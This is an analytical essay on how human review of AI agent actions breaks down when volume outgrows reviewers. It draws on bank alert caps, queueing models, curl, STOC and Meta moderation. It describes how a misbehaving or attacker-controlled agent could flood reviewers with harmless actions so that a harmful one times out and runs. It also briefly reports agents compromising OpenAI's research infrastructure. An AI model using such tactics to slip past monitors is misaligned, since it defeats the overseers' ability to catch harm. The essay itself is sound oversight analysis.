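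Some of the extra actions may add no risk. An agent that used to change a file in one step might now read it, run a test, make the change and run the test again. If all 900,000 extra actions were harmless steps like these and were scored as harmless, the riskiest 1,000 actions would be the same as before. Reviewers would still cover 53% of the risk in the concentrated case, even though the share of actions reviewed had fallen to 0.1%.

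The share of risk reviewed falls if the same risk is divided among more steps. Suppose each of the original 100,000 actions becomes ten steps, each with a tenth of the risk. Total expected harm stays at $100,000 a day, but 1,000 reviews now cover all ten steps of only 100 tasks, and the share of risk reviewed drops from 53% to 39%. Reviewing whole tasks would restore the 53% if a reviewer could judge ten steps in the time that one used to take. Splitting can't explain all the growth in agent activity, because a fivefold increase in users within five months brings new tasks, as do people who run several agents at once.

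The strongest reason to doubt the calculation is that it treats harmful actions as separate events, when many may share a cause. For example, a misleading tool description could lead every agent to delete the wrong folder. Once a reviewer notices one case, the company can fix the description and prevent the rest. For harms like these, the important figure is the chance of catching at least one case, which can rise as agent activity grows.

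Suppose such a fault makes one action in 10,000 harmful, and those actions are scored like any other harmful action in the α = 2 case. At 100,000 actions a day, the fault causes 10 harmful actions. Reviewers have an 8% chance of catching each one and a 57% chance of catching at least one that day. At a million actions a day, it causes 100 harmful actions. The chance of catching each one falls to 2.5%, but the chance of catching at least one rises to 92%. At the higher volume, the fault does ten times as much damage per day but is probably discovered sooner.

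One discovery can change the conditions under which many agents run. When OpenAI learned in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran its training environments and brought it back with much tighter restrictions.

But the 92% depends on scores varying from one case to the next. Actions with the same cause tend to look alike, so they may all get nearly the same score. If that score is above the threshold, reviewers will find the fault almost at once. If it is below, they will never see a case, however many there are, unless they also sample actions at random. A threshold that rises with volume can also hide a fault that reviewers would have seen before. For example, reviewers would have seen a fault whose actions all score 1% every day when the chance of harm needed for review was 0.5%, but it would disappear from the queue once the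 threshold rose to 1.6%.

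## Banks that fixed the number of alerts by staffing

Few companies publish the thresholds they use for AI agents, so the harm missed when a threshold is set by staff capacity mostly has to be calculated. Banks have left better records of this practice. For at least five years, managers at U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, set the number of alerts that people examined according to the size of the staff. The government later obtained internal memos, the bank's own test results and a partial count of what the bank had missed.

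### From a transaction to a report

The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. The report, called a suspicious activity report, goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces the act. Law enforcement agencies can use it to open or extend an investigation. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime. It normally has only 30 days to file after detecting facts that may call for a report.

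U.S. Bank used a commercial program called SearchSpace to select accounts for human review, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018). Its Security Blanket tool scored each transaction every month by how unusual it was for that customer, added up the scores for each account, and raised alerts on the accounts with the highest totals. The bank also ran 22 "queries", rules that raised alerts when they found particular signs of suspicious activity. An investigator examined each account with an alert and decided, among other things, whether to file a report.

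An alert corresponds to an agent action sent for review after it has run, and the investigator is the reviewer.

### A fixed number of alerts

The vendor of SearchSpace recommended setting Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of using a threshold based on risk. U.S. Bank followed this advice and then reduced the number from a high of 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. It also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts. An account with a high score could therefore go unexamined if enough other accounts scored higher.

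According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank capped its alerts because this allowed it to employ fewer people. For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators, and it still had only about 30 in 2012, when its assets were over $340 billion. One employee noted that the number of query alerts the team worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels", and called this a risk. The Department of Justice dates the note to 2007 at the latest.

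In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin". He projected 47% more alerts and more than twice as many inquiries from law enforcement. A few months later he asked to discuss hiring. The chief compliance officer instead limited the monitoring to what the existing staff could handle. The bank's review capacity was partly its own choice, because it paid investigators less than its competitors did and lost some of them as a result.

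A second rule suppressed alerts regardless of risk. Once a query had raised an alert on an account, the queries raised no more alerts on it for 90 days, even if the first alert had led to a report. Based on a later check of only three queries, the rule blocked an estimated 6,000 to 6,900 worthwhile alerts in 2013, about as many as Security Blanket would raise in a year at 500 a month. The rule saved time by ignoring accounts that had recently looked suspicious. An agent system that stops asking about a type of command once a user has approved it could fail in the same way.

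Even the alerts that did appear were sometimes too many to review. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found alerts on more than 57,000 customers, though some may have been counted twice. The bank had examined fewer than 100 of them.

### Testing just below the line

From 2007, U.S. Bank staff ran below-threshold tests on the queries to find out what the thresholds were missing. They sampled alerts that fell just below the thresholds, which nobody would normally have seen, and had investigators work them like any others. They then counted how many led to a suspicious activity report. A threshold was probably low enough if almost none did, but if many did, the bank was missing activity it had to report and should have lowered the threshold and tested again.

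In November 2011 the staff concluded that an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a report over the past year. The Department of Justice describes the same results as a range, from 30% to 80%. In the earlier example of a company whose agent activity grows tenfold, the chance of harm just below the threshold rose to 1.6%, much less than even the low end of that range.

At a rate of 50%, two more investigations would have produced one more legally required report. Each wilful failure to report carried a maximum penalty of $25,000 to $100,000, depending on the size of the transaction. An alert just below the line therefore carried half that as a potential liability, or $12,500 to $50,000, before counting any harm from the crime. An investigation would have cost far less, so skipping these alerts saved the bank money only as long as no regulator found the missing reports.

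Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests instead in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests kept revealing a problem it had not fixed. In 2009, the anti-money-laundering officer had written that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should respond to the tests by working more alerts. Below-threshold testing creates a written record of what a company has chosen not to examine. That record is a liability for a manager who can't get more staff, and ending the tests costs much less than acting on their results.

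Senior management learned of the caps in 2014 and hired a consultant, who sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the query limits the year before. The consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 27% to 50%, but even 27% would be too high to justify ending reviews at those limits. Activity in 21 of 97 accounts below the Security Blanket limit was similarly hard to explain.

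The caps lasted so long partly because compliance staff kept them from people who could have removed them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal regulator, had warned several times against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff, and compliance employees avoided telling the regulator about the caps. In 2013 some employees described the caps in a draft presentation for the chief executive, who was best placed to fund more investigators. The compliance chief removed the references, so the presentation left out the evidence that would have justified the extra staff.

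### What the bank had missed

After a settlement with the OCC in 2015, U.S. Bank carried out a look-back, which meant going through old transactions again without the former limits and filing the reports it should have filed at the time. FinCEN separates the results by cause:

| Failing | Late reports | Suspicious activity |
|---|---|---|
| Alert suppression | 1,528 | over $318 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | over $380 million |
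| Transfers through a money transmitter | 431 | over $12 million |
| All failings | 2,121 | over $700 million |

Only the first row measures the damage from limiting alerts. Its figure is too low, because each look-back covered only six months and the bank had capped alerts for years.

Alert suppression accounts for 72% of the late reports but less than half of the money. The reports on high-risk customers and cash vault services involved over $2 million each on average, about ten times as much as those from alert suppression. U.S. Bank's customer ratings had left out basic facts such as citizenship and occupation, so it had rated some dangerous customers on incomplete information. Extra investigators would have been slow to find these customers, just as extra reviewers would be slow to find harmful agent actions that score as routine.

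FinCEN's penalty was $185 million, of which $70 million went to the Treasury. The OCC imposed $75 million, and the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million to settle criminal charges. These amounts overlap, and Bethencourt's *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures* puts the combined total at more than $613 million. That total covers all the failings, so nobody can say what the caps alone cost. At an assumed $100,000 a year per investigator, it would have paid for a second team of 30 for about 200 years.

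In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring inadequate, and he had received the memos about overstretched staff. FinCEN found that the team was too small to review even the reduced number of alerts. A personal fine matters because an executive in his position would otherwise have had little to lose. The bank would have had to pay for more investigators, while the harm from missed reports fell mostly on other people.

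### Wachovia's 300 alerts a month

Wachovia, a large bank that Wells Fargo took over at the end of 2008, had limited its alerts to suit its staffing before U.S. Bank did. It handled more than six million wire transfers a month for foreign banks and routinely adjusted its monitoring system so that these produced about 300 alerts a month, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010). At times there were as few as 80. The unit responsible had started in 2005 with as few as three people. The OCC (2010) criticized the bank for "too much emphasis on staffing considerations when setting alert parameters".

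The number of alerts also didn't show how much work each one involved. The average alert covered 1,400 transactions, and some covered as many as 30,000. If three people had shared 300 average alerts, each would have had about 140,000 transactions to examine in a month, which is more than anyone can examine properly. A company that groups agent actions into sessions and counts each session as one review could misjudge its reviewers' workload in the same way.

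When Wachovia removed the caps in April 2009, the number of alerts began to fluctuate and at times exceeded 500 a month. Suspicious activity varies from month to month, so a steady 300 alerts a month should have been a warning in itself. The increase was fairly modest, and a unit of three might have covered it by hiring two or three more people, though they would also have needed smaller alerts.

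Pressure to clear the queue also affected the quality of reviews. In 2008 Wachovia's staff closed a backlog of about 5,000 alerts on cash transactions without referring them for further investigation. In a sample of 100 of those alerts, 85 showed signs of suspicious activity.

Wachovia settled without admitting or denying the findings. It forfeited $110 million, which also satisfied FinCEN's penalty, and paid the OCC another $50 million. FinCEN's *Civil Money Penalty Assessed Against Wachovia Bank* (2010) describes the penalty as the agency's largest to that point. U.S. Bank kept its own alert caps for another four years.

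### Whether the caps were defensible

One defence of capping alerts is that most are false alarms, so investigating more of them mainly wastes investigators' time. The look-back partly supports this. It produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts. The consultant also estimated that there would have been 561 more reports if the Security Blanket limit had been 1,000 a month between April 2006 and December 2008, instead of being reduced to 500. The bank would have had up to 16,500 more alerts to investigate, with perhaps only one report for every 29.

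But an average is little help in deciding where to stop. Just below the query limits, about half of the sampled transactions led to reports. In the look-back, which examined many more accounts and several kinds of failing, the rate was about 9%. A score that works reasonably well should produce a falling rate, and a bank can sensibly stop when the rate gets low enough. U.S. Bank stopped where the rate was still about 50%, which is too high to call those alerts mostly false alarms.

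A stronger form of the defence is that a report does not prove a crime. Filing one costs a bank little, while failing to file can bring a penalty, so investigators have a reason to file when in doubt. A 50% filing rate may therefore correspond to a much lower rate of actual crime. FinCEN described some of the late reports as troubling but did not say how many led to a prosecution. The case is clear evidence that U.S. Bank failed to file required reports, but weaker evidence of how much harm the public suffered.

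Defenders of the caps could also point out that regulators want banks to concentrate on higher risks. Since 2021 the Bank Secrecy Act has called for programmes that direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities. In a proposed rule, FinCEN (2026) accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction and says examiners should not second-guess reasonable decisions about resources.

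Like the triage argument, this supports ranking accounts by risk but doesn't justify a fixed number of alerts. U.S. Bank cut Security Blanket's alerts from 1,500 to 500, but not because the risk had fallen by two thirds.

### The rules on staffing and thresholds

American law does not require a specific number of alerts or investigators. The Bank Secrecy Act requires internal controls, a compliance officer, training and an independent audit. Under the federal examination manual that applied to U.S. Bank, a bank should provide enough money and staff for its risks. Part 504, a rule New York added in 2017, requires state-supervised banks to base their monitoring on risk, test it, fund it adequately and certify their compliance every year.

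When FinCEN penalised U.S. Bank, it noted that it had already told the industry it considered it reckless to cap alerts based on staffing.

Under FinCEN's 2026 proposal, a bank that had properly set up its programme could face a major penalty only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out, which would make enforcement harder in some respects. The Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) still described the federal plans as proposals in late October.

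U.S. Bank would probably have failed under the proposed rule too. Examiners would ask whether a bank knew, or should have known, that a shortage of resources was undermining its programme, and whether it acted. According to FinCEN, a bank might find out through independent testing, comments from examiners, indicators such as growing backlogs, or concerns raised by staff. U.S. Bank had many warnings from its examiners and staff, and its own tests also indicated the problem. A large backlog was less likely to reveal it, because the caps kept most of the excess from becoming alerts.

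A bank that never tested below its threshold would have fewer warnings to ignore. The words "should have known" and the requirement for independent testing help with this, but the proposal lets banks choose their own methods and doesn't specifically require the test that exposed U.S. Bank's caps.

### What carries over to AI agents

The same mechanism applies to AI review almost unchanged, and the incentives are similar. Extra reviewers cost money every month, but the harm from an unreviewed item may never appear in the accounts of the team that skipped it. U.S. Bank's employees described the problem in writing several times, so better information alone would not have been enough to fix it.

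U.S. Bank had a legal duty to look for and report suspicious activity, and the OCC had the authority to ask how it did so. The OCC's questions in 2014 led the bank to hire outside lawyers to investigate, and the caps on alerts became known. A company that runs coding agents usually has no comparable duty to examine risky actions or to tell a regulator where its threshold is. It could set its threshold to fit its staffing for years without breaking any law, and nobody could require it to go back and review the actions it had left unchecked.

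Banks could also look for their errors later. U.S. Bank still had the records of 1.7 billion deposit account transactions, so it could run them through the software again and file the missing reports, although late reports are less useful to investigators. A company that keeps full logs of its agents' actions can search them in the same way. It may get clearer answers, because a deleted database is easier to confirm than money laundering, but the search won't restore the database.

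Agents also leave less time to discover a mistake. U.S. Bank capped alerts for at least five years, and it was penalized almost four years after it began to remove the caps. Agent activity is unlikely to keep growing 4.6-fold a year for five years, but if it did, it would increase about 2,000-fold.

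## What happens to actions waiting in a full queue

If a company keeps its threshold fixed instead of capping reviews as U.S. Bank did, a shortage of reviewers makes actions wait in the queue. The waits become long well before the reviewers reach full capacity.

Suppose one reviewer can finish 20 reviews an hour and takes actions in order of arrival. If an action arrived exactly every three minutes and every review took exactly three minutes, nothing would ever wait. In practice actions arrive in clusters, and the reviewer can't use a quiet spell to get ahead, because there is nothing to review yet. The simplest model in queueing theory assumes that actions arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average. If the reviewer can finish μ reviews an hour and λ actions arrive, with λ smaller than μ, the average time from arrival to decision is

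1 / (μ − λ) hours.

The gap μ − λ is the reviewer's spare capacity, which is all they have for working through a cluster.

| Arrivals an hour | Load on the reviewer | Average time to a decision | Time to work off ten extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 hours | 50 hours |
| 22 | 110% | grows without limit | never |

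At 19.8 arrivals an hour, the average action waits nearly five hours for a three-minute review. At 22, the backlog grows by about two actions an hour, so about 80 are waiting after a 40-hour week. If the number of actions grows 4.6-fold a year, as computing capacity for agents recently did, arrivals rise from 16 an hour to 20, the most one reviewer can check, in less than eight weeks.

The model can overestimate or underestimate waits. If every review took exactly three minutes, the time spent waiting would be half the model's estimate. If a team starts 50 agents at nine o'clock every morning, the waits will be longer than estimated.

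Sharing a queue greatly shortens waits. If ten reviewers had separate queues, each at 90% load, an action would wait 27 minutes on average. If they shared one queue, it would wait two minutes. But a large team gets less warning before waits become long. With 20 reviewers on a shared queue, the average wait is under a minute at 90% load and about half an hour at 99.5%. If the number of actions needing review grows 4.6-fold a year, load rises from the first level to the second in 24 days.

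### Putting urgent actions first

Most teams would not review strictly in order of arrival. Suppose that 4 of the 19 actions an hour score high enough to count as urgent, and that the reviewer takes urgent actions first after finishing the current review. Urgent actions then get a decision in about 7 minutes instead of 60, and the other 15 take about 74 minutes. The others take longer because, as Myers explains in *Priority Queueing*, an ordinary item waits for everything already in the queue and for every urgent item that arrives before its turn.

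Priority matters most in an overloaded queue. At 22 arrivals an hour, 4 of them urgent, the urgent actions still get a decision in about 7 minutes. The reviewer has time for only 16 of the 18 ordinary ones, so the backlog is all ordinary actions. If the reviewer always picks the highest score next, the same low-scoring actions stay at the bottom and nobody ever examines them. The reviewer's capacity then sets the score below which actions go unchecked, and no manager chose that threshold. If urgent actions also grew 4.6-fold a year, they would take all the reviewer's time in a little over a year.

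All this assumes that the score puts the right actions first. A harmful action that scores as ordinary waits 74 minutes, longer than the 60 minutes it would wait without priority. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) gives the calculation for software that moves suspicious medical scans up a radiologist's list. The average wait for diseased patients is the wait for flagged scans times the share of diseased patients the software flags, plus the wait for unflagged scans times the share it misses. By the same calculation, if the score rates 90% of harmful actions as urgent, their average time to a decision is about 13 minutes, and the misjudged 10% account for more than half of that. Priority shortens the average for harmful actions whenever the score does better than chance, but in the overloaded queue, the misjudged ones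 may never be reviewed.

A score that detects one harm well can also delay review of harms it doesn't detect. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) simulated a radiologist reading brain scans with two AI devices, one for blocked arteries and one for subdural bleeding. Neither device checked for subarachnoid bleeding, which the researchers had ranked as more urgent than subdural bleeding. Scans of patients with either targeted condition were read sooner, but patients with subarachnoid bleeding waited longer than they would have without AI. A study that measured only the two targeted conditions would have missed this delay.

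Mastrianni and colleagues also simulated loosening a device so that it flags more scans. With only the blocked-artery device in use, the delay for patients with subdural bleeding was under 15 minutes at the best setting and rose to about 50 minutes as false alarms filled the front of the queue. With both devices in use, a looser subdural device sometimes flagged subarachnoid bleeding by mistake, which shortened those patients' waits. A few false alarms can therefore protect against harms the score was not designed to find. The researchers have not been able to confirm these results in a clinic, although clinical data supported an earlier version of the model with one device and one disease.

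Moving an item up the queue saves time only if the queue is causing the delay. UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, found in a trial that the median time to a CT scan was 53 days whether or not AI prioritised the chest X-rays. Similarly, an agent's action on a database table may reach the reviewer in 7 minutes and then wait until morning for the one developer who knows whether the table is still in use.

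A common safeguard is a maximum wait, after which any action goes to the front. This works while the reviewers have spare capacity. In an overloaded queue, so many old actions reach the limit that urgent ones wait behind them. Reserving perhaps a tenth of reviewer hours for the bottom of the queue is safer, since it takes a fixed amount of reviewer time away from urgent actions and gives the company some information about what it is leaving unexamined.

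### Holding the action or letting it run

If the company holds every action for review, users' tasks stop until a reviewer decides. Holding also limits the backlog if each agent stops at its held action. A company with 30 agents can then never have more than 30 actions waiting, which is an hour and a half of work for the reviewer. The backlog can exceed that limit if the agents carry on with other steps in the meantime, or if impatient users start more agents.

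Conditions can also change while an action waits for review. A deletion that was safe when the agent proposed it at nine may be dangerous by three because someone has since put live data in the table. The harness should therefore check the conditions again before it runs an approved command. The delay itself can also do harm, for example when an agent is trying to restart a failed payment server.

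Letting an action run and reviewing it later spares the user the wait but may harm someone else, perhaps a customer who never agreed to the arrangement. This is reasonable only if the action is reversible and the review comes in time to undo it. A review desk that works round the clock and receives 10% more work than it can handle falls another hour behind every ten hours. After 70 days it is a week behind, and if the company keeps backups for seven days, the backup will be gone by the time a reviewer finds a bad deletion. Undoing an action also gets harder as other work comes to depend on it.

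Paying a stranger or publishing a password can't be undone, so those actions should wait for review. The company can make some other actions reversible, for instance by having the harness move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, or by delaying outgoing email for an hour. The agent can then keep working while a reviewer checks the action, as long as the check happens while the action can still be reversed.

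### When the time limit passes

Many queues have a time limit, and a default decides what happens to actions that reach it. Suppose an action leaves the queue if no reviewer has started on it within an hour. Under the same assumptions about arrivals and review times, 2.6% of actions time out at 19 arrivals an hour and about 10% at 22. The backlog stops growing at roughly an hour's work, so a manager who looks only at its length or the average wait could think the reviewers are keeping up.

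If the default is to allow an action when its time in the queue runs out, users put up with the delay and the people exposed to the harm still get no protection. When the reviewer takes actions in order of arrival, the 10% that run unexamined are the ones that happened to arrive at a busy time, whatever their risk. Raising the threshold to remove the same number would at least drop the actions with the lowest scores. Allowing on time-out also lets a badly behaved agent, or an attacker who controls one, get past review by flooding the reviewer with harmless actions and waiting for the harmful one to time out. Meta has in effect allowed on time-out by closing unread reports about social media posts, because the posts stay up.

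Blocking an action when its review times out protects people the action could harm, but it also stops the user from completing an action that was probably harmless. The agent may then try again, which lengthens the queue that caused the time-out. Blocking isn't always safe either, since an agent stopped halfway through moving a database can leave both copies unusable.

The company doesn't need the same default for every action. If a blocked action costs the user $10 in lost time, the company should allow it when its expected harm, p × L, is below $10 and block it otherwise. Reversibility enters through L:

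- If the company can repair the damage for $500, it should allow the action up to a 1 in 50 chance of harm.
- If the loss is $10,000, the limit is 1 in 1,000.
- If the action could destroy a database worth $500,000, the limit is 1 in 50,000.

Few scoring systems are precise enough to identify a 1 in 50,000 chance of harm. For irreversible actions that could cause large losses, the practical rule is therefore to block them if time runs out before they are reviewed, unless the delay could do comparable damage.

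### Sending less to the reviewers or asking less of them

Raising the threshold for review increases the risk to people whom the newly unreviewed actions could harm, and they are unlikely to know about it. The remaining actions get much faster decisions. Cutting arrivals from 19 an hour to 16 reduces the average time to a decision from an hour to 15 minutes, but three more actions an hour go unexamined. It makes sense for reversible actions to be the first to go unreviewed, since a complaint or a later check can still correct them.

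A queue that accepts everything can be nearly as bad as no review. Lykouris and Weng model posts that do harm for as long as people can see them, so a late review prevents little. They prove that if a platform sends every post to reviewers, or sends none, its average loss beyond the best achievable with the same staff can grow in proportion to how long posts stay in view. With their rule, which admits fewer posts as the queue lengthens, this extra loss grows only with the square root of that time. Agent actions held before they run do no harm while they wait, so the result applies mainly to actions that run first and are reviewed later.

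Shortening each review can greatly reduce waits when the reviewer is near full capacity. At 22 arrivals an hour, going from 3 minutes to 2.5 raises the reviewer's capacity from 20 to 24 an hour and turns an endlessly growing backlog into an average wait of about half an hour. But shorter reviews are usually weaker, which again increases the risk to the people whom missed harms affect. The reviewer also bears some of the risk, because their name is on the approval. Rushed approvals are harder for a manager to spot than unreviewed actions, because they look the same as careful approvals in the logs. If reviews have to get shorter, the company should shorten those for actions it can undo.

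### Slowing the agents

The company can instead slow its agents so that fewer actions need review. The company and its users lose some output, but no harmful action that a review would have stopped gets through. The reduction can be modest, since going from 22 reviewable actions an hour to 19, a 14% cut, brings the average time down to an hour. A 27% cut brings it down to 15 minutes. Agents that mostly read files and run tests don't need to slow down, since they send little to the queue.

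Slowing the agents during a busy afternoon is easy to justify when their actions are irreversible, because the company can make up lost time more easily than lost data. If the work is urgent or easy to undo, it is usually better to let it run and review it later. Slowing agents as a lasting policy is a bigger decision, since the lost output adds up every day.

### Limiting what comes in

An organisation can't control how fast outsiders send it work, but it can limit what it accepts. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, did this for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes how AI tools now let people produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions to ITCS, another theory conference, had just risen 66%, and those to the machine-learning conference ICLR had grown from 20,000 to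 60,000 in a year. The STOC committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and perhaps many more without new rules.

STOC capped each author at five papers, made all submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. Its public list still showed 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number and above the top of the forecast. If three people read each paper, the 99 committee members would have about 50 papers each, compared with about 24 each if there were 800 papers.

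The cap may have helped, since nobody knows how many papers would have been submitted without it. But a limit per author doesn't limit the total when the number of authors can grow, and five papers is a generous limit for most researchers. A company that limits each agent to five pending reviews would have the same problem as soon as its users started more agents. To control the queue, it would need to limit the total for each team or for the whole company.

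The video works differently, by requiring more effort from the author of each submission. It must run for 20 to 30 minutes with a human author visible, and under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* a paper without one is treated as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A company could similarly require a written justification with every request for review, but an agent could produce one in seconds. The requirement would reduce requests only if a person had to spend time on it, or if each review came out of the budget of the team that asked for it.

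Limits like these hurt the people turned away, including those with good work. STOC's *Call for Papers* lets authors ask the chair for an exception. The machine-learning conference AISTATS allows up to 12 papers per author, but only three for anyone who has never had a paper accepted at one of four named conferences. It rejects any excess at random. A past acceptance is a clue to quality that is easy to check, but the rule is hardest on newcomers.

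The developers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, received a similar flood of vulnerability reports and had far fewer people to read them. They paid $500 for a minor security flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, told LWN that about one report in six had once described a real flaw, but that this fell to one in 20 or 30 as people sent in reports written by AI. The developers banned people who submitted such reports, but the reports kept coming, according to Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop*. They ended the payments at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reported that people could still report flaws, unpaid, through the code-hosting site GitHub.

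Even one real flaw in 30 reports is a far higher rate than the 1 in 2,000 at which a $4 review paid for itself in the earlier example. A vulnerability report takes much longer to check than a single command, but a flaw in software as common as curl could do much more than $10,000 of damage. Judged by expected harm, the reports were probably still worth reading, but the developers had run out of time and had to limit them. Removing the payment was a sensible way to do this because it discouraged people who were gambling on a reward, while anyone could still submit a report. It may also have put off some skilled researchers. Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

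Intake limits are riskier for curl than for STOC because their effects are harder to reverse. An author who can't submit a sixth paper to STOC can send it to another conference a few months later, but a vulnerability that nobody reports stays in the software, and the next person to find it may be an attacker.

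## Content moderation when reports exceed reviewers

Social media companies have the same shortage of reviewers on a far larger scale, and they can't easily tell their users to post less. The best-documented case is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Since 2020, the Oversight Board, an outside body Meta created, has ruled on appeals against the company's decisions about posts and questioned the company about how it makes them.

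The Oversight Board's 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* reported that Meta was trying to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, for example by removing a post or covering it with a warning screen. Spending one minute checking each of those decisions would have required more than 200,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Even with 99% accuracy, Meta would have made a million mistakes a day.

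Meta can mistakenly leave up a post that does harm or remove one that breaks no rule. Wrongly blocking an agent's action usually wastes somebody's time, but wrongly removing a post can silence a person who is reporting a crime or a war.

### Ranking by severity, spread and likelihood

Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which were trivial or clearly within the rules. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a change from reviewing posts in the order they arrived to reviewing the most harmful first. Software now ranks the posts, whether users reported them or the software found them.

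The ranking has three main factors, which Meta still listed in November 2024. Severity is how likely the post is to lead to harm, online or offline. Virality is how quickly people are sharing it. The third factor is the likelihood that it breaks the rules. Ranking by these factors is close to ranking by p × L, the probability of harm times the loss, where p is the likelihood of a violation and L combines severity and spread. If two posts are equally likely to break the rules and equally harmful to each viewer, but one will reach 100,000 people and the other 1,000, reviewing the first prevents a hundred times as much harm.

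Meta's software may remove a post without human review if it rates the post as nearly certain to break the rules. Reviewers therefore see mostly uncertain cases. Meta sets the threshold above which the software acts alone, but the threshold below which posts go unreviewed depends on how many posts reviewers have time to check.

Speed matters because, as Meta told the Board, people see most posts while they are fresh. If half of a post's remaining views come every 12 hours, a review after two days could prevent only about 6% of the views, and a review after five days about 0.1%. That reasoning favors reviewing fast-spreading posts first and eventually giving up on old ones. But ranking by spread works badly for people harmed by slow-moving posts. A picture mocking one woman's injuries may matter a great deal to her even if it never goes viral.

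### Guaranteed review and leftover capacity

Cross-check is Meta's programme for avoiding wrongful removals. When software or a reviewer decides that a post breaks the rules, cross-check can suspend the penalty and send the post for another human review. In 2022, posts generally stayed up during that review, and people could keep sharing them.

Meta kept lists of users whose posts always got the extra review, including governments, news organisations, celebrities and business partners. For other users, an algorithm called the cross-check ranker selected posts based on how sensitive the topic and the account were, how severe the penalty was, how many people the post would probably reach, and how likely the first decision was to be wrong.

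The same regional teams reviewed both groups and had to review the listed users' posts first. They reviewed the algorithm's choices in the time left, with some help from contractors. If nobody reached a post within two to four days, it left the queue and Meta applied the original penalty. Meanwhile, the ranker kept adding newer posts with higher priority.

When reviewers got to the algorithm's choices, they usually found that the penalty was a mistake. They overturned about 80% of the penalties they reviewed in early 2022 and about 70% between March and May. At those rates, four reviews would save about three harmless posts. Curl's developers, by comparison, had to read 20 or 30 reports to find one real flaw. A wrongly removed post usually does much less harm than an unfixed vulnerability, but a review with a 70% chance of correcting a mistake still seems worth the time.

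Mistakes were probably less common among the posts that timed out, because reviewers started with the highest-ranked posts and the ranking was partly based on the chance of a mistake. Meta could measure the difference by having people review a random sample of timed-out posts, as U.S. Bank did with alerts below its thresholds.

Some of the overturned penalties may also have been correct. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. It did say that, for these posts, preventing wrongful removals generally mattered more than limiting views of harmful content, because of "the perception of censorship". Reviewers who know this may let some harmful posts through, so part of the 70–80% could be due to leniency.

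Even so, the original penalty looks like a poor default for many of these posts. If a post has a probability p of breaking the rules, removing it unread is better only when

p × (harm of leaving up a bad post) > (1 − p) × (harm of removing a good one).

With overturn rates of 70% and 80%, p is 0.3 and 0.2, so to justify removal, leaving up a bad post would have to do at least 2.3 or 4 times as much harm, respectively, as removing a good one. Intimate images posted without consent easily meet either threshold, but a borderline joke probably doesn't. Waiting two to four days reduces both harms, since fewer people are still looking at the post. But a wrongful removal can also count as a strike against the user's account, and that harm doesn't shrink as views decline.

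The Board recommended using overturn rates to decide how quickly and how strictly to act on different kinds of posts. Meta agreed to study the rates but refused to base decisions on them, arguing that this could create an assumption of guilt before review. The objection is weak when no one reviews the post, because applying the original penalty already assumes that the user broke the rules.

### What listed users got

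Posts by listed users, by contrast, could stay up indefinitely. A final decision took more than five days on average, about 12 days for posts from the United States, and about 17 days for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. The longest wait was 222 days. Meta's target for the first extra review was between 12 and 120 hours, depending on severity.

Part of the delay came from the number of reviews. Before removing a listed user's post, Meta put it through at least two more reviews after the initial decision, and sometimes four. If any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up. Suppose each reviewer wrongly clears a harmful post one time in ten, independently of the others. Two extra reviews would leave 19% of harmful posts up, and four would leave 34%. Extra reviews make wrongful removal less likely, but when any one reviewer can clear a post, they also leave more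 harmful posts up.

The backlog sometimes included serious violations, although Meta told the Board that it consisted of posts assessed as probably low in severity. The Board cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that people viewed the video 56 million times in a little over a day before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. Neymar had more than 100 million followers and the violation was serious, so the post should have come near the top of any ranking by severity and spread.

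Some listed users deserve a guarantee. Wrongly removing a health agency's post during an epidemic, for example, could endanger many people. But a large audience also increases the harm from a post that does break the rules, so it justifies reviewing the post quickly, not leaving it up in the meantime.

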